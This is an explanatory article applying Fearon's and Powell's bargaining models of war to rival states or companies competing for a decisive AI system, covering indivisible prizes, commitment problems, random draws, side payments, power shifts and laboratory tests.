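# Bargaining failure over indivisible AI capabilities and commitment problems between rivals

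## Why rivals who could settle sometimes fight

Bargaining theory is the study of how parties divide something they both want, and why they sometimes fail to agree even when a deal would leave both better off. Economists use it to explain strikes and lawsuits, and political scientists use it to explain war. Researchers now also apply it to advanced AI, where the parties are rival states or companies and the dispute is over the world's most capable AI system.

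Suppose two rivals, A and B, each want to be the one to train and control a single decisive AI system. Building it takes a frontier training run, the computation that produces a model at or beyond the best existing capability. The system would be decisive because of the lead it might bring. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a "strategic monopoly" on power that would leave the fate of rivals to its holder. Nobody knows whether an AI system could confer such a lead. Patell and Guest think it far from clear, because the holder would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. They add that a government that merely believes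 in the danger may still act on it. Can A and B agree on who gets the system, or will they fight over it?

### Fearon's puzzle

The usual starting point is the political scientist James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon observed that wars recur even though they are costly. Every war ends with some distribution of whatever the two sides were disputing, and if they had agreed on that distribution beforehand, both could have had it without fighting. Both sides know in advance that war will be costly, so both have a reason to look for a deal that avoids it. A good explanation of war therefore has to identify what stops them from finding or keeping such a deal.

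Several familiar explanations fail this test. The absence of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose an expensive way of settling a dispute. The expectation that both sides will profit doesn't explain it either, as an example from Slantchev's (2005) lecture notes, *Causes of War*, shows. Two states dispute a territory worth $10 billion. The first has a 65% chance of winning a war that would cost it $2 billion, and the second has a 35% chance and would spend $1 billion. After these costs, the first state gains $4.5 billion on average and the second $2.5 billion, so both can expect to profit from war. But those gains total only $7 billion, so a peaceful division of the territory could give each state what it expects from war and leave another $3 billion to share.

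### The basic model

The same reasoning works in general. If A and B fight over a prize worth 1, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models fighting as destroying a fraction d of the prize. The winner gets the remaining 1 − d, and the loser gets nothing. On average, A gets p(1 − d) from fighting and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d), for a total of 1 − d. A settlement divides the full 1, so the two have an extra d to share if they can avoid the fight.

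Let x be A's share in a settlement, which leaves B with 1 − x. A does better by settling if x is more than p(1 − d). B does better by settling if 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), that is, if x is less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives a width of d, so the range exists whenever fighting destroys anything.

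Take p = 0.6 and d = 0.2. A's payoff from fighting is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and B's is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B will concede anything up to 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. Any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 therefore beats fighting for both. If they settle at 0.6, for instance, A gains 0.12 over its payoff from fighting and B gains 0.08. Other values of p and d move the range or stretch it:

| p | d | A's payoff from fighting | B's payoff from fighting | Shares for A that beat fighting for both |
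|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

A change in p shifts the range without narrowing it, so a lopsided contest is in principle as easy to settle as an even one, though the weaker side gets less. Powell draws out a consequence that many people find odd, which is that B would rather concede than fight even if A starts with nothing. Suppose that A currently holds only 0.3 of the prize. It expects 0.48 from a fight, so it will fight unless B offers more. If B raises A's share to 0.48, B keeps 0.52, against the 0.32 it could expect from fighting. A ends up no better off than it would have been after a fight, so the whole saving goes to B, whatever A's initial share. If A made the final offer instead, it could push its share up to 0.68 and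 keep the saving for itself. The bargaining procedure decides who gets d, but relative strength shapes the terms in both cases, even though neither side uses force.

The range is wider when the damage is larger relative to the stakes. Fearon gives each side its own cost of war, measured against the value of winning, so his range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost. In the worked example, those costs are 0.12 and 0.08. If advanced AI makes winning far more valuable without making the fight more destructive, d falls, and only shares between 0.57 and 0.62 suit both sides, as in the last row of the table. A deal still exists but is easier to miss, and Fearon suggests that bluffing and the temptation to strike first both do more harm when the range is narrow.

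Two of the model's assumptions are less restrictive than they look. The model treats a fight as a lottery for the whole prize, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of teaching slides from 2023, points out that p can equally stand for the fraction of the prize that A would hold after an indecisive fight, since the average is the same. The calculation above also treats each side as indifferent between a sure half of the prize and a coin toss for all of it. Most leaders probably prefer the sure half, which widens the range because they want to avoid the risk of a fight as well as its expense. A leader who likes such gambles would narrow the range, but Fearon doubts that many such leaders have existed and names Hitler as a possible exception.

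### What the model assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

A and B are each assumed to be a single, rational actor, though real governments and companies are neither. Fearon considers wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm very important in practice, but he sets them aside to study the harder case. Slantchev justifies this choice by arguing that if even actors who calculate perfectly can end up fighting, better judgement and more goodwill will not be enough to prevent it.

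The model also assumes that both sides know p, that p stays the same over time and does not depend on who moves first, that the prize can be divided into shares of any size, and that both sides keep their promises. Each of the main explanations of bargaining failure drops one of these assumptions.

**The prize is indivisible.** An indivisible prize is a contested good that must go whole to one side, or that the two sides can split in only a few ways. Thrones and sacred places are the standard examples. If the prize must go whole to one side, A's share can only be 0 or 1, neither of which is between 0.48 and 0.68. One possible remedy is a side payment, which gives something else of value to the side that goes without the prize. Another is a costless lottery, an agreed random draw that awards the prize with the same odds as a fight but without the destruction. In the example, A would expect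 0.6 and B 0.4. With AI, both sides may also be able to enjoy what a system produces even if only one controls it. The prize share, S, is the fraction of the gains from an advanced AI system that goes to the side that did not deploy it first. At S = 0 the first to deploy keeps everything, and at S = 0.5 the two sides split the gains evenly.

In a commitment problem, a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it, and nothing can stop it from doing so. Verification, which lets one side check that the other is keeping an agreement, helps with only part of this problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), notes that verification does not change the payoffs. Verification can reassure a side that wants to cooperate if the other does too, but it cannot restrain a side that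 profits from cheating even after being caught.

**Power shifts, or striking first gives an advantage.** A power shift, written Δ, is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a fight. A side that expects to weaken may launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger. A side launches a pre-emptive attack because striking first is better than being struck first. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "pre-emptive" for a war to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence, which would be a preventive war in the older vocabulary.

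**Information is hidden.** Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. If A and B each have secret grounds for confidence, the smallest shares they will accept can add up to more than the whole prize. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate.

These explanations overlap. Fearon treats shifting power and first strikes as kinds of commitment problem, because a side that is about to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep honouring today's terms. He considers the argument from indivisible prizes logically sound but less convincing than the others. Powell argues that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem too.

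The argument also assumes that peace costs nothing to maintain. Rivals who settle may still have to arm themselves for as long as the settlement lasts, and Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if the long-run cost of deterring an attack exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat. In the worked example, the two sides save 0.2 by not fighting. If they had to spend more than 0.2 between them on guarding the peace, no division could leave both better off than fighting. For AI rivals, guarding the peace might include a permanent effort to stay level with each other.

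### What counts as fighting

"Fighting" between AI rivals includes more than war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating sabotage, from covert operations to degrade a rival's training runs, to cyberattacks, to physical strikes on datacentres. One side can also impose sanctions or cut off the other's supply of chips, at some cost to its own exporters. The two can also race, in which case p is A's chance of finishing first, and d includes the duplicated spending and whatever goes wrong because both sides are rushing.

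People disagree about how much a race destroys. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. In the model, d is 0.2 whether the race is certain to destroy a fifth of the prize or has a one-in-five chance of ruining all of it for both sides through haste. A dangerous race therefore leaves more room for a deal than a safe one, provided that both sides believe it is dangerous. Harm to everyone else does not widen the range of deals both would accept, because A and B weigh only their own losses.

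In an open conflict between nuclear powers, p depends on resolve as well as strength. In the same collection, Fearon compares such a conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the outcome can prevail over a side with stronger conventional forces. He also doubts that the prize is as large as many suppose, because he thinks human-level or more capable AI is unlikely to let its owner disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. He considers the chance of a decisive first-mover gain too small to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack.

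Covert sabotage fits the model less well than war does. The collection's editors point out that cyberattacks and assassinations may never be discovered, which weakens any threat to punish them. A rival may therefore be able to fight while appearing to honour a settlement.

### States and firms

States have no authority above them that can enforce an agreement. But if one company breaks a contract with another, the injured company can sue, and a court can award damages or order the other company to fulfill the contract. The assumption that promises hold is therefore much closer to the truth for two companies under the same legal system than for two governments.

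Costly conflict still occurs where there are courts, since companies often sue each other. Fearon notes an exact parallel between his account of war and the economics of lawsuits. The two parties to a lawsuit could save the cost of a trial by settling on the expected verdict, but they may fail to because each knows things about its own case that the other does not.

The two kinds of rival are also hard to separate in AI. Companies are building the leading American systems, but Patell and Guest expect that the government may buy their most strategic capabilities or become more involved in their work. In 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each. Foreign governments may assume that a company and its government are closely connected even when they are not. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the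 board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state.

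## The view that an indivisible prize leaves nothing to agree on

If the AI system that A and B both want must go whole to one of them, the side left with nothing would do better by fighting. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, A is the stronger side, but B would get 0 if A were awarded the system and can expect 0.32 from fighting. If B were awarded it instead, A would get 0 and could expect 0.48 from fighting. This explanation of war is appealing because it applies even when the two sides know each other's strength exactly and keep every promise they make.

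A prize that comes in a few large pieces can cause the same problem. Suppose A and B can split it only into halves. An even split works in the example, since 0.5 lies inside the bargaining range of 0.48 to 0.68. But if fighting destroys only a twentieth of the prize, the range shrinks to between 0.57 and 0.62, and half is too little for A. A prize made of n equal pieces always has a workable split if d is greater than 1/n, because the range is then wider than one piece. Such prizes are therefore most dangerous when fighting destroys little. Fearon likewise says that small losses from fighting, together with bad luck, could make war over such a prize rational.

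### When a sure award fails

These numbers overstate the problem in one respect. In the model behind them, fighting destroys part of the prize, but the loser loses nothing except the prize. B therefore expects to gain from a fight whenever it has any chance of winning, and it would fight even at odds of a hundred to one against it. In reality, a defeated state has also lost soldiers, and a company that comes second in a race has still spent money on chips.

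In Fearon's version of the model, each side bears a fixed cost of fighting, cA or cB, whether it wins or loses. If A has probability p of winning a prize worth 1, A expects p − cA from a fight and B expects 1 − p − cB. When p = 0.9 and cB = 0.2, B expects 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1. B would rather get nothing, so it gives way and A takes the whole prize without a fight.

A sure award to A fails only if 1 − p − cB is above zero, and a sure award to B fails only if p − cA is above zero. Both fail when p lies between cA and 1 − cB, which means that both sides expect to gain from fighting. With costs of 0.2 each, that happens at any p between 0.2 and 0.8:

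| p | A's payoff from fighting | B's payoff from fighting | Sure award that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | Everything to A |

When the two costs are equal, the danger zone is centered on even odds, so rivals of nearly equal strength are the most likely to find that no award is acceptable to both. Unequal costs move the zone. If a war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.6, B gives way when the odds are even. If the two costs add up to more than the value of the whole prize, the zone disappears, because at least one side always prefers getting nothing to fighting. Sometimes both do, and the outcome depends on who backs down first.

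Higher stakes widen the range of p in which no sure award works, because the costs of war become smaller relative to the prize. If a war would do the same damage as before but the prize were ten times as valuable, costs of 0.2 each would become 0.02, and the range would run from 0.02 to 0.98. A rival with a 5% chance of winning would then fight rather than accept nothing. This is the most worrying form of the argument for anyone who believes that a single AI system could be decisive, because it no longer requires the rivals to be closely matched.

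### Fearon's doubts

Fearon offered two possible examples of an indivisible issue, abortion in domestic politics and the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne, but said neither was wholly convincing. He doubted that indivisibility causes many wars, mainly because negotiators can usually bargain over more than the disputed thing itself. Most international disputes involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can ask for something on another, or for money. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Even if an issue has only two outcomes, the sides can take turns or draw lots. Fearon noted that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

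Fearon admits that states often find such devices difficult or impossible to use. President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war anyway. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain. The rival candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but Fearon doubts that anyone proposed this, because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He also thinks that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In such cases the obstacle to compromise is politics, often domestic politics, rather than the nature of the throne or the land.

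Powell argues that rivals could always draw lots for an indivisible prize, and that they fail to agree because they cannot bind themselves to accept the result. Other political scientists give indivisibility more weight, though they disagree about what causes it.

### Homelands

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that an ethnic dispute is likely to lead to war when a minority demands independence for the territory it lives in and the state regards that territory as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can make a deal. By "indivisible" she means that dividing the territory would destroy what makes it valuable, and her example is the baby that King Solomon proposed to cut in half.

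The two sides have different reasons for refusing to compromise. A minority sees its homeland as part of what makes it a people, since controlling the land lets it protect its language and practise its faith. The state may go to war to keep even a poor region that drains its budget, because letting one region go could lead others to follow. Toft thinks Czechoslovakia could split peacefully because no other group remained to follow the Slovaks' example.

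In her main case, Toft compares Russia's dealings with two of its republics, Tatarstan and Chechnya. Both demanded greater independence from 1991, and Moscow feared the precedent each would set. Tatarstan moderated its demands and signed a treaty in February 1994. Chechnya held out for full independence, and Russia sent in troops that December. Toft traces the difference to where people lived. The Tatars were dispersed across Russia, while the Chechens were a majority in their own region, which gave them both the means to fight for a state and a stronger claim to one.

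Toft also tested the argument on Minorities at Risk, a dataset of politically active ethnic and religious groups. It scores rebellion from 0 (none reported) to 7 (protracted civil war), and she used each group's highest score between 1985 and 1998. Groups that formed a majority in one region averaged 2.78, compared with about 1.2 for groups concentrated in a region where they were a minority, 0.7 for dispersed groups and 0.3 for urban groups. Groups living in what they saw as their homeland rebelled more. Groups in resource-rich regions rebelled somewhat less, the opposite of what we would expect if states fought mainly to keep valuable land.

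These figures fit Toft's account but do not establish it. None of them measures whether anyone regarded the territory as indivisible. Her indicator for the fear of precedent had no statistically significant effect, but 91% of the groups lived in states with three or more concentrated groups, so she had few other cases to compare them with. A regional majority is also better able to fight than a scattered minority, so it may rebel more often simply because it has a better chance of winning.

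Toft replies to Fearon that pointing to side payments still leaves unexplained why some groups accept compensation and others refuse it. The Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all turned down such offers. These refusals count against the assumption that everything has a price, but a group might also refuse because the offer is too small or because it does not expect the state to honour it.

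### Sacred places

Ron Hassner argues in *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), which he summarises on his web page *holy places*, that sacred sites, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience them. People go to such a site to commune with the divine and may regard a rival group's rituals there as sacrilege, so sharing the site can damage what they value about it.

Hassner's leading case is the site in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call Haram al-Sharif, where the failure to reach a settlement led to the clashes of 2000. Another is Ayodhya in India, where a dispute between Hindus and Muslims ended in the destruction of a mosque in 1992. He also describes more successful compromises, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. He concludes from the Mecca crisis that governments should work with religious authorities, who can interpret the rules about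 what may happen at a holy place. He is still pessimistic, and thinks that rival groups can share only small folk shrines of marginal importance. Case studies like these show how such a dispute can resist settlement, but not how often one leads to violence.

In *The Path to Intractability*, Hassner argues that territorial disputes become harder to resolve the longer they last, because people increasingly see the territory as a single whole with clear boundaries and no substitute. On this account, a prize that was divisible at first can become indivisible while the parties delay.

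The anthropologist Richard Sosis agrees that shrines and holy objects are generally indivisible, but he does not extend this to whole countries. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, he argues that a shrine has definite boundaries while a holy land is largely an idea, so believers can give up some of the land and keep the idea intact. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred Gaza's governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the remaining settlers in 2005. Sosis also cites research on symbolic concessions, such as apologies, which have little economic value but matter a great deal to the parties. A group that refuses money may therefore still accept compensation of another kind.

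### How bargaining can make a prize indivisible

Stacie Goddard thinks the parties can make a territory indivisible by the way they argue over it. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she argues that each side has to justify its claim and chooses the justification it thinks will win the most support. Some justifications build ties with the other side's supporters and leave room for a deal. Others appeal to one audience and alienate the rest, until the side that used them can no longer recognise its opponent's claim as legitimate, even if neither side intended this.

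Her evidence comes mainly from Ireland. In *Ulster Will Fight* (2009), she recounts that all sides in the nineteenth century regarded shared sovereignty as a legitimate settlement, under which the Irish could be a separate nation and still be subjects of the British Crown. Liberals and Irish constitutional nationalists introduced a Home Rule Bill in April 1912, confident that it would pass, but British Conservatives refused to accept self-government for Ireland unless it excluded the north. Nationalists saw partition as an affront to the nation's integrity, Irish parties came to reject any allegiance to the Crown, and compromise proved impossible from 1912 to 1921.

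Religious and national divisions in Ireland were much older than 1912, so they cannot by themselves explain why positions hardened when they did. This is Goddard's best argument, and she uses it in *Constructing Indivisibility* (2009) against theories that reduce indivisibility to ethnic and religious attachments. She also criticises rational-choice theorists for assuming the problem away. But a commitment problem would also fit the timing, since Northern Protestants may have feared what a parliament in Dublin would do once it held power.

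Toft argues, in a passage that Sosis quotes, that people whose beliefs have made a prize indivisible can make it divisible again only if those beliefs are relatively easy to change. Otherwise, a territory that people have come to see as indivisible is, for practical purposes, no different from one that really is.

### Why advanced AI looks like such a prize

Two rivals can each own a capable AI system, but only one can have it first, however many systems they build. If most of the value lies in the lead, as it would with the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the side that comes second may gain little from its own system.

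It also seems that only one party can have final control of a single system. Two governments could share a system's use and income, but if they gave it conflicting instructions, either one government would have to prevail or the system would have to do nothing until they agreed. Some political theorists make a similar claim about states. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* quotes Hans Morgenthau's view that two authorities cannot both be sovereign over the same territory. Goddard's history of Ireland is a reason for caution, since politicians on all sides there once thought they could share sovereignty.

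An AI system is more like the strategic and economic assets that Toft considers divisible than like a homeland or a shrine. She considers those assets divisible because a state can accept compensation for losing them, and gives the example of the deal between Russia and Ukraine that left Russia with all the Soviet nuclear weapons. Goddard's mechanism applies more easily to AI. A government that justifies its AI programme by telling voters that the country must win a race, or that a rival must never have the technology, may find it hard to defend a shared arrangement later, even if engineers can build one.

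## The view that the real obstacle is enforcement

According to Powell, rivals who fight over an indivisible prize would both prefer a costless lottery to fighting, but they lack a way to enforce that deal.

### A fight as an expensive lottery

A fight over an indivisible prize works like a lottery that destroys part of the prize. The two sides could instead hold a draw with the same odds and keep the prize intact. In the worked example, a draw that A has a 60% chance of winning gives A 0.6 on average instead of 0.48, and B 0.4 instead of 0.32. The odds don't have to match those of the fight. A gains from any draw that gives it more than a 48% chance, and B gains from any draw that gives A less than 68%, so both would gain from a coin toss.

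The argument also applies to disputes much messier than a single battle, because Powell considers any costly way of settling a dispute. Suppose A ends up with the prize with probability pA and B with probability pB, and the process destroys a fraction dA of the prize's value if A wins and dB if B wins. A then expects pA(1 − dA) and B expects pB(1 − dB). Drawing lots at the same odds would give them pA and pB, which is more for both as long as dA and dB are above zero. If A would win 60% of the time and destroy a tenth of the prize, and B could win only by a long war that ruined half of it, they would expect 0.54 and 0.2 from fighting, against 0.6 and 0.4 from drawing lots. A race to build an AI system is also a costly way of settling a dispute, so the argument applies there too.

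This generality partly answers the objection by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (2000) that most explanations treat war as the result of a choice made before it begins, although states can keep negotiating while they fight. Wagner saw war as part of the bargaining, not as an alternative to it. Powell's general version allows for offers and counter-offers during such a war, which a single throw of the dice leaves out. Powell also drew on Fearon's brief remarks about random allocation and on Wagner's unpublished 2004 manuscript, *War and the State*, which he credits with an insightful discussion of the problem of indivisible prizes.

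Powell compares the draw to arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute can save the expense of a trial by going to an arbitrator, and both gain if their chances are about the same as in court. This works only if the ruling binds them, so that the loser can't sue anyway or refuse to comply.

People do use random draws when someone can hold them to the result. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, mention a Florida judge who ordered opposing lawyers to settle a disagreement with rock-paper-scissors. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's played the same game for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art. In both cases, the loser could not take the prize by force.

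### After the draw

Without enforcement, a draw between rival states only postpones the war, because whichever side loses would do better to fight than to accept the result. Before the draw, B expects 0.4. If it loses, it has nothing, but it can still expect 0.32 from a fight. If A loses, it can expect 0.48 from a fight.

Both sides find a lottery for the prize attractive before the draw, but the loser will not accept the result. Dividing the prize avoids this problem. If A holds 0.6 of it and B holds 0.4, each has more than it could expect from fighting, so the settlement lasts without enforcement.

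A side payment can fix this. Suppose A wins the draw and compensates B. B has no reason to fight if it receives at least 0.32, and A would rather pay than fight if it keeps at least 0.48, so any payment between 0.32 and 0.52 works. If B wins, it has to pay A between 0.48 and 0.68. A payment of 0.5 would therefore work whoever won. With payments this large, the rivals hardly need a draw, since they could award the prize to A and have it pay B between 0.32 and 0.52. A would be left with between 0.48 and 0.68, the same range that dividing the prize would have allowed.

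The timing of the payment matters as much as its size. If A pays everything at once, B can keep the money and still fight, for a total of s + 0.32. A would therefore have to pay in instalments and stop if B attacked, so that B would lose the remaining payments by attacking. But A would keep paying only while B could still threaten it.

Linking issues is a way to make a side payment in kind. A might take the AI system and give way to B on a border or a trade restriction. A may give up less this way than by paying money, because the two sides may value the concession differently. If A loses 0.2 from a concession that is worth 0.4 to B, A is left with 0.8 and B gets more than it could from fighting. Neither side has to trust the other if both parts of the bargain take effect at the same moment, but if A gets the system this year and is supposed to lift the trade restriction next year, B is relying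 on a promise.

The rivals could also take turns holding the prize, swapping at regular intervals. Let δ be the value today of a benefit worth 1 that arrives one turn later. A side that has just given up the prize waits one turn, holds it for the next, and keeps alternating, which is worth δ/(1 + δ) on the same scale as the other payoffs. A will hand over the prize peacefully only if that exceeds the 0.48 it could expect from fighting, which requires δ to be above 0.92. B needs only 0.32, so δ above 0.47 is enough. If A discounts the future by 5% a year, it will accept one-year turns, for which δ is 0.95, but not two-year turns, for which δ is 0.90. Shorter turns are therefore safer, provided that holding the prize does not change the odds of a fight.

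Differences in patience can also wreck an agreed handover. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) models a war that takes time, with each side keeping a fixed share of the disputed good while it lasts. Its opening example is the Tamil Tigers, who held territory with their own courts and a bank for more than two decades before losing the Sri Lankan civil war. An impatient side may start a war it expects to lose, because it can enjoy its share of the good until the war ends.

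Suppose, to put numbers on the model by Spaniel and his co-authors, that A has an 80% chance of winning a war and that B would hold the whole prize, worth 1, while it lasted. War costs each side 0.2 for as long as it continues. A is patient and gives the war years only 10% of the weight, while B gives them 70%. A then expects 0.70 from war and B expects 0.62. These add up to 1.32, more than the prize is worth, so no fixed division can satisfy both, but a timed handover could. If B kept everything for as long as the war would have lasted and then gave up 80% of it, A would get 0.72 and B would get 0.76. But when the handover came due, B would be left with 0.2 if it complied and could expect 0.62 from fighting. A foresees this and rejects the deal. Spaniel and his co-authors compare this to a weighted coin flip over an indivisible prize, which also fails because the promise to honour it is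 not credible.

### When the prize makes its holder stronger

The analysis so far has assumed that the loser of the draw is as strong after the handover as before it. An advanced AI system might change that. The effect is easiest to derive from Fearon's version of the model, with a fixed cost of fighting of 0.2 for each side. Δ is the amount by which holding the system raises a side's chance of winning a fight.

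If A wins the draw and takes the system, B's chance of winning a fight falls from 0.4 to 0.4 − Δ. After costs, B expects 0.2 − Δ from fighting, so it accepts its loss if Δ is more than 0.2. If B gets the system instead, A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − Δ, and A accepts its loss only if Δ is more than 0.4. For any odds and costs, the award to A is stable when Δ exceeds 1 − p − cB, and the award to B is stable when Δ exceeds p − cA. So if the system makes its holder powerful enough, the loser will accept the result of the draw without a treaty or compensation.

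This derivation assumes that the handover has already happened. Between the draw and the handover, B knows that it has lost the draw but still has its old 40% chance of winning if it attacks. Its expected payoff is 0.2 if it attacks at once and zero if it waits. The more powerful the system will make A, the surer B can be that it will not get another chance to win.

Compensation is harder to arrange in this case. Once A holds the system, it has no reason to keep paying the instalments, because B can no longer threaten to fight. If A pays in advance, B can take the money and attack while it is still strong enough. Unless A can bind itself in some other way, it has to pay at the same moment it receives the system.

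If the rivals drew lots for a finished object, they could transfer it at the moment of the draw, leaving almost no time for the loser to back out. In a draw over a frontier training run, the winner would get only the right to build the system and would still have to train it. The loser would have to hold back until training was finished, despite having its own chips and weapons.

Handing over power in small steps might avoid the problem, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist and so gives a state a reason to refuse. Powell gives two examples of territory that was itself a source of military strength, Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that rivals can avoid war over such objects if small concessions shift power only slightly.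 The side making demands can take a little at a time, so that its rival never does better by fighting than by conceding.

Powell found that a sudden jump in power, such as from gaining control of a mountain pass, can break this pattern. In one version of the model, war is certain once the jump exceeds d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in the worked example. A single decisive AI system would probably be more like the mountain pass than the gradual concessions. The chips needed to build it can be divided into smaller amounts, which could make them easier to bargain over.

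### Objections to the lottery argument

Powell's argument does not depend on how leaders feel about risk. A leader who likes risk might prefer war to a safe compromise, but would prefer a random draw to war because it offers the same gamble without the damage. A cautious leader who dislikes both would still dislike the draw less. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument extends to leaders who like risk.

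Disagreement about the odds is more serious. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning a fight at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.5. A will accept only a draw that gives it at least a 56% chance of the prize, and B will concede at most 60%, so the range of acceptable draws shrinks from twenty percentage points to four. If A put its chance at 0.8, it would insist on 64%, and no draw would satisfy both. When fighting loses a fifth of the prize, a suitable draw exists only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1.25. Powell sets this difficulty aside by assuming that both sides have the same information. In their survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

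Leaders may also have personal reasons to refuse. Powell models a government that shares whatever the country wins with a domestic opposition. Suppose the faction in office keeps four-fifths and the other gets one-fifth. The leader of A has a 50% chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90% chance after winning a war. War is worth about 0.36 to this leader, allowing for possible defeat. A settlement is worth only half the share it gives the country, so the leader will not accept a share below 0.71, but B will not concede more than 0.68. A random draw with a 60% chance of success is worth even less to the leader, at 0.30. The leader therefore chooses a war that leaves the country worse off on average.

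Powell treats this as another commitment problem, between the leader and the opposition. Both factions would gain if the opposition could commit to rewarding the leader for making peace, but the opposition would have no reason to do so once in office.

A government might be unable to stake its country's survival on a coin toss, even if a war would carry the same odds. Powell's comparison assumes that people care who gets the prize and how much harm the dispute does, but not how the winner got it. That seems wrong for the holy places Hassner describes, since believers might regard the coin toss itself as sacrilege. It may also be wrong for national independence. Citizens who would accept defeat in war might overthrow a government that had lost their independence in a coin toss, and its successor might not feel bound by the result.

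In *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War*, Wolford and Rider study the related problem of a government that may be unwilling or unable to make its own subjects comply with an international agreement. They find that peace is assured if the government is militarily strong enough to demand terms its subjects will tolerate. If the government is weaker, the other state may have to compensate it for enforcing the agreement.

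### Whether the new label explains anything

Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, kept to two broad causes of war, information and commitment. Not everyone has adopted this classification. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare still listed indivisible goods as a separate cause in 2023.

Powell himself warns that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label. If the inability to make binding promises leads to war in a different way in every case, grouping the cases together explains little. The explanation must also account for how fighting overcomes the problem, since rivals who cannot trust each other before a war have no obvious reason to do so afterwards. Leventoğlu and Slantchev offer one answer in a model first presented in 2005, where destruction makes peace more credible by reducing what the rivals could gain from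 continuing to fight. A war over an indivisible prize may end when the loser is too weak to take the prize back.

In the basic model, war requires both an indivisible prize and a lack of enforcement. The rivals would accept a draw for the whole prize if someone could enforce the result. They would not need an enforcer if they could divide the prize, because each could then hold more than it expected from fighting. It is therefore reasonable for Powell to call the result a commitment problem, but indivisibility still matters. The label is useful mainly because it directs attention to the handover and to what would stop the loser from attacking, even when the rivals cannot share the prize.

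### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested some of these ideas by having volunteers compete for money. In the usual design, two people each choose how much to spend to improve their chance of winning a single prize, and neither gets the money back. This spending represents the destruction in a war.

Kimbrough and colleagues ran such contests with 180 students and gave about half of them the option of settling by a binding toss of a fair coin. The prize was 100 experimental francs, worth US$4 in total. In some pairs, the stronger player's spending counted one and a half times as much as the weaker player's, giving the stronger player a predicted 60% chance of winning. In others it counted four times as much, which raised the predicted chance to 80%. Either player could refuse the coin and force a contest. In theory, the stronger player should accept the coin only if their chance of winning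 a contest is below about 71%, so when the coin was available, the closely matched pairs were predicted never to fight and the lopsided pairs always to fight.

The closely matched pairs fought 40% of the time and the lopsided pairs 63%. Fights usually happened because the stronger player had refused the coin. The difference between the pairs was in the predicted direction, but much smaller than predicted. One reason may be that the stronger players' better option was worth only 14 francs more on average than the worse one. The coin still saved closely matched pairs a lot of money. After spending on contests, they kept an average of 75.8 francs out of 100 when a coin was available and 44.9 when it was not. The experiment tests only part of Powell's argument, because it offered the lopsided pairs a fair coin. A coin weighted towards the stronger player could in principle have satisfied both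 players.

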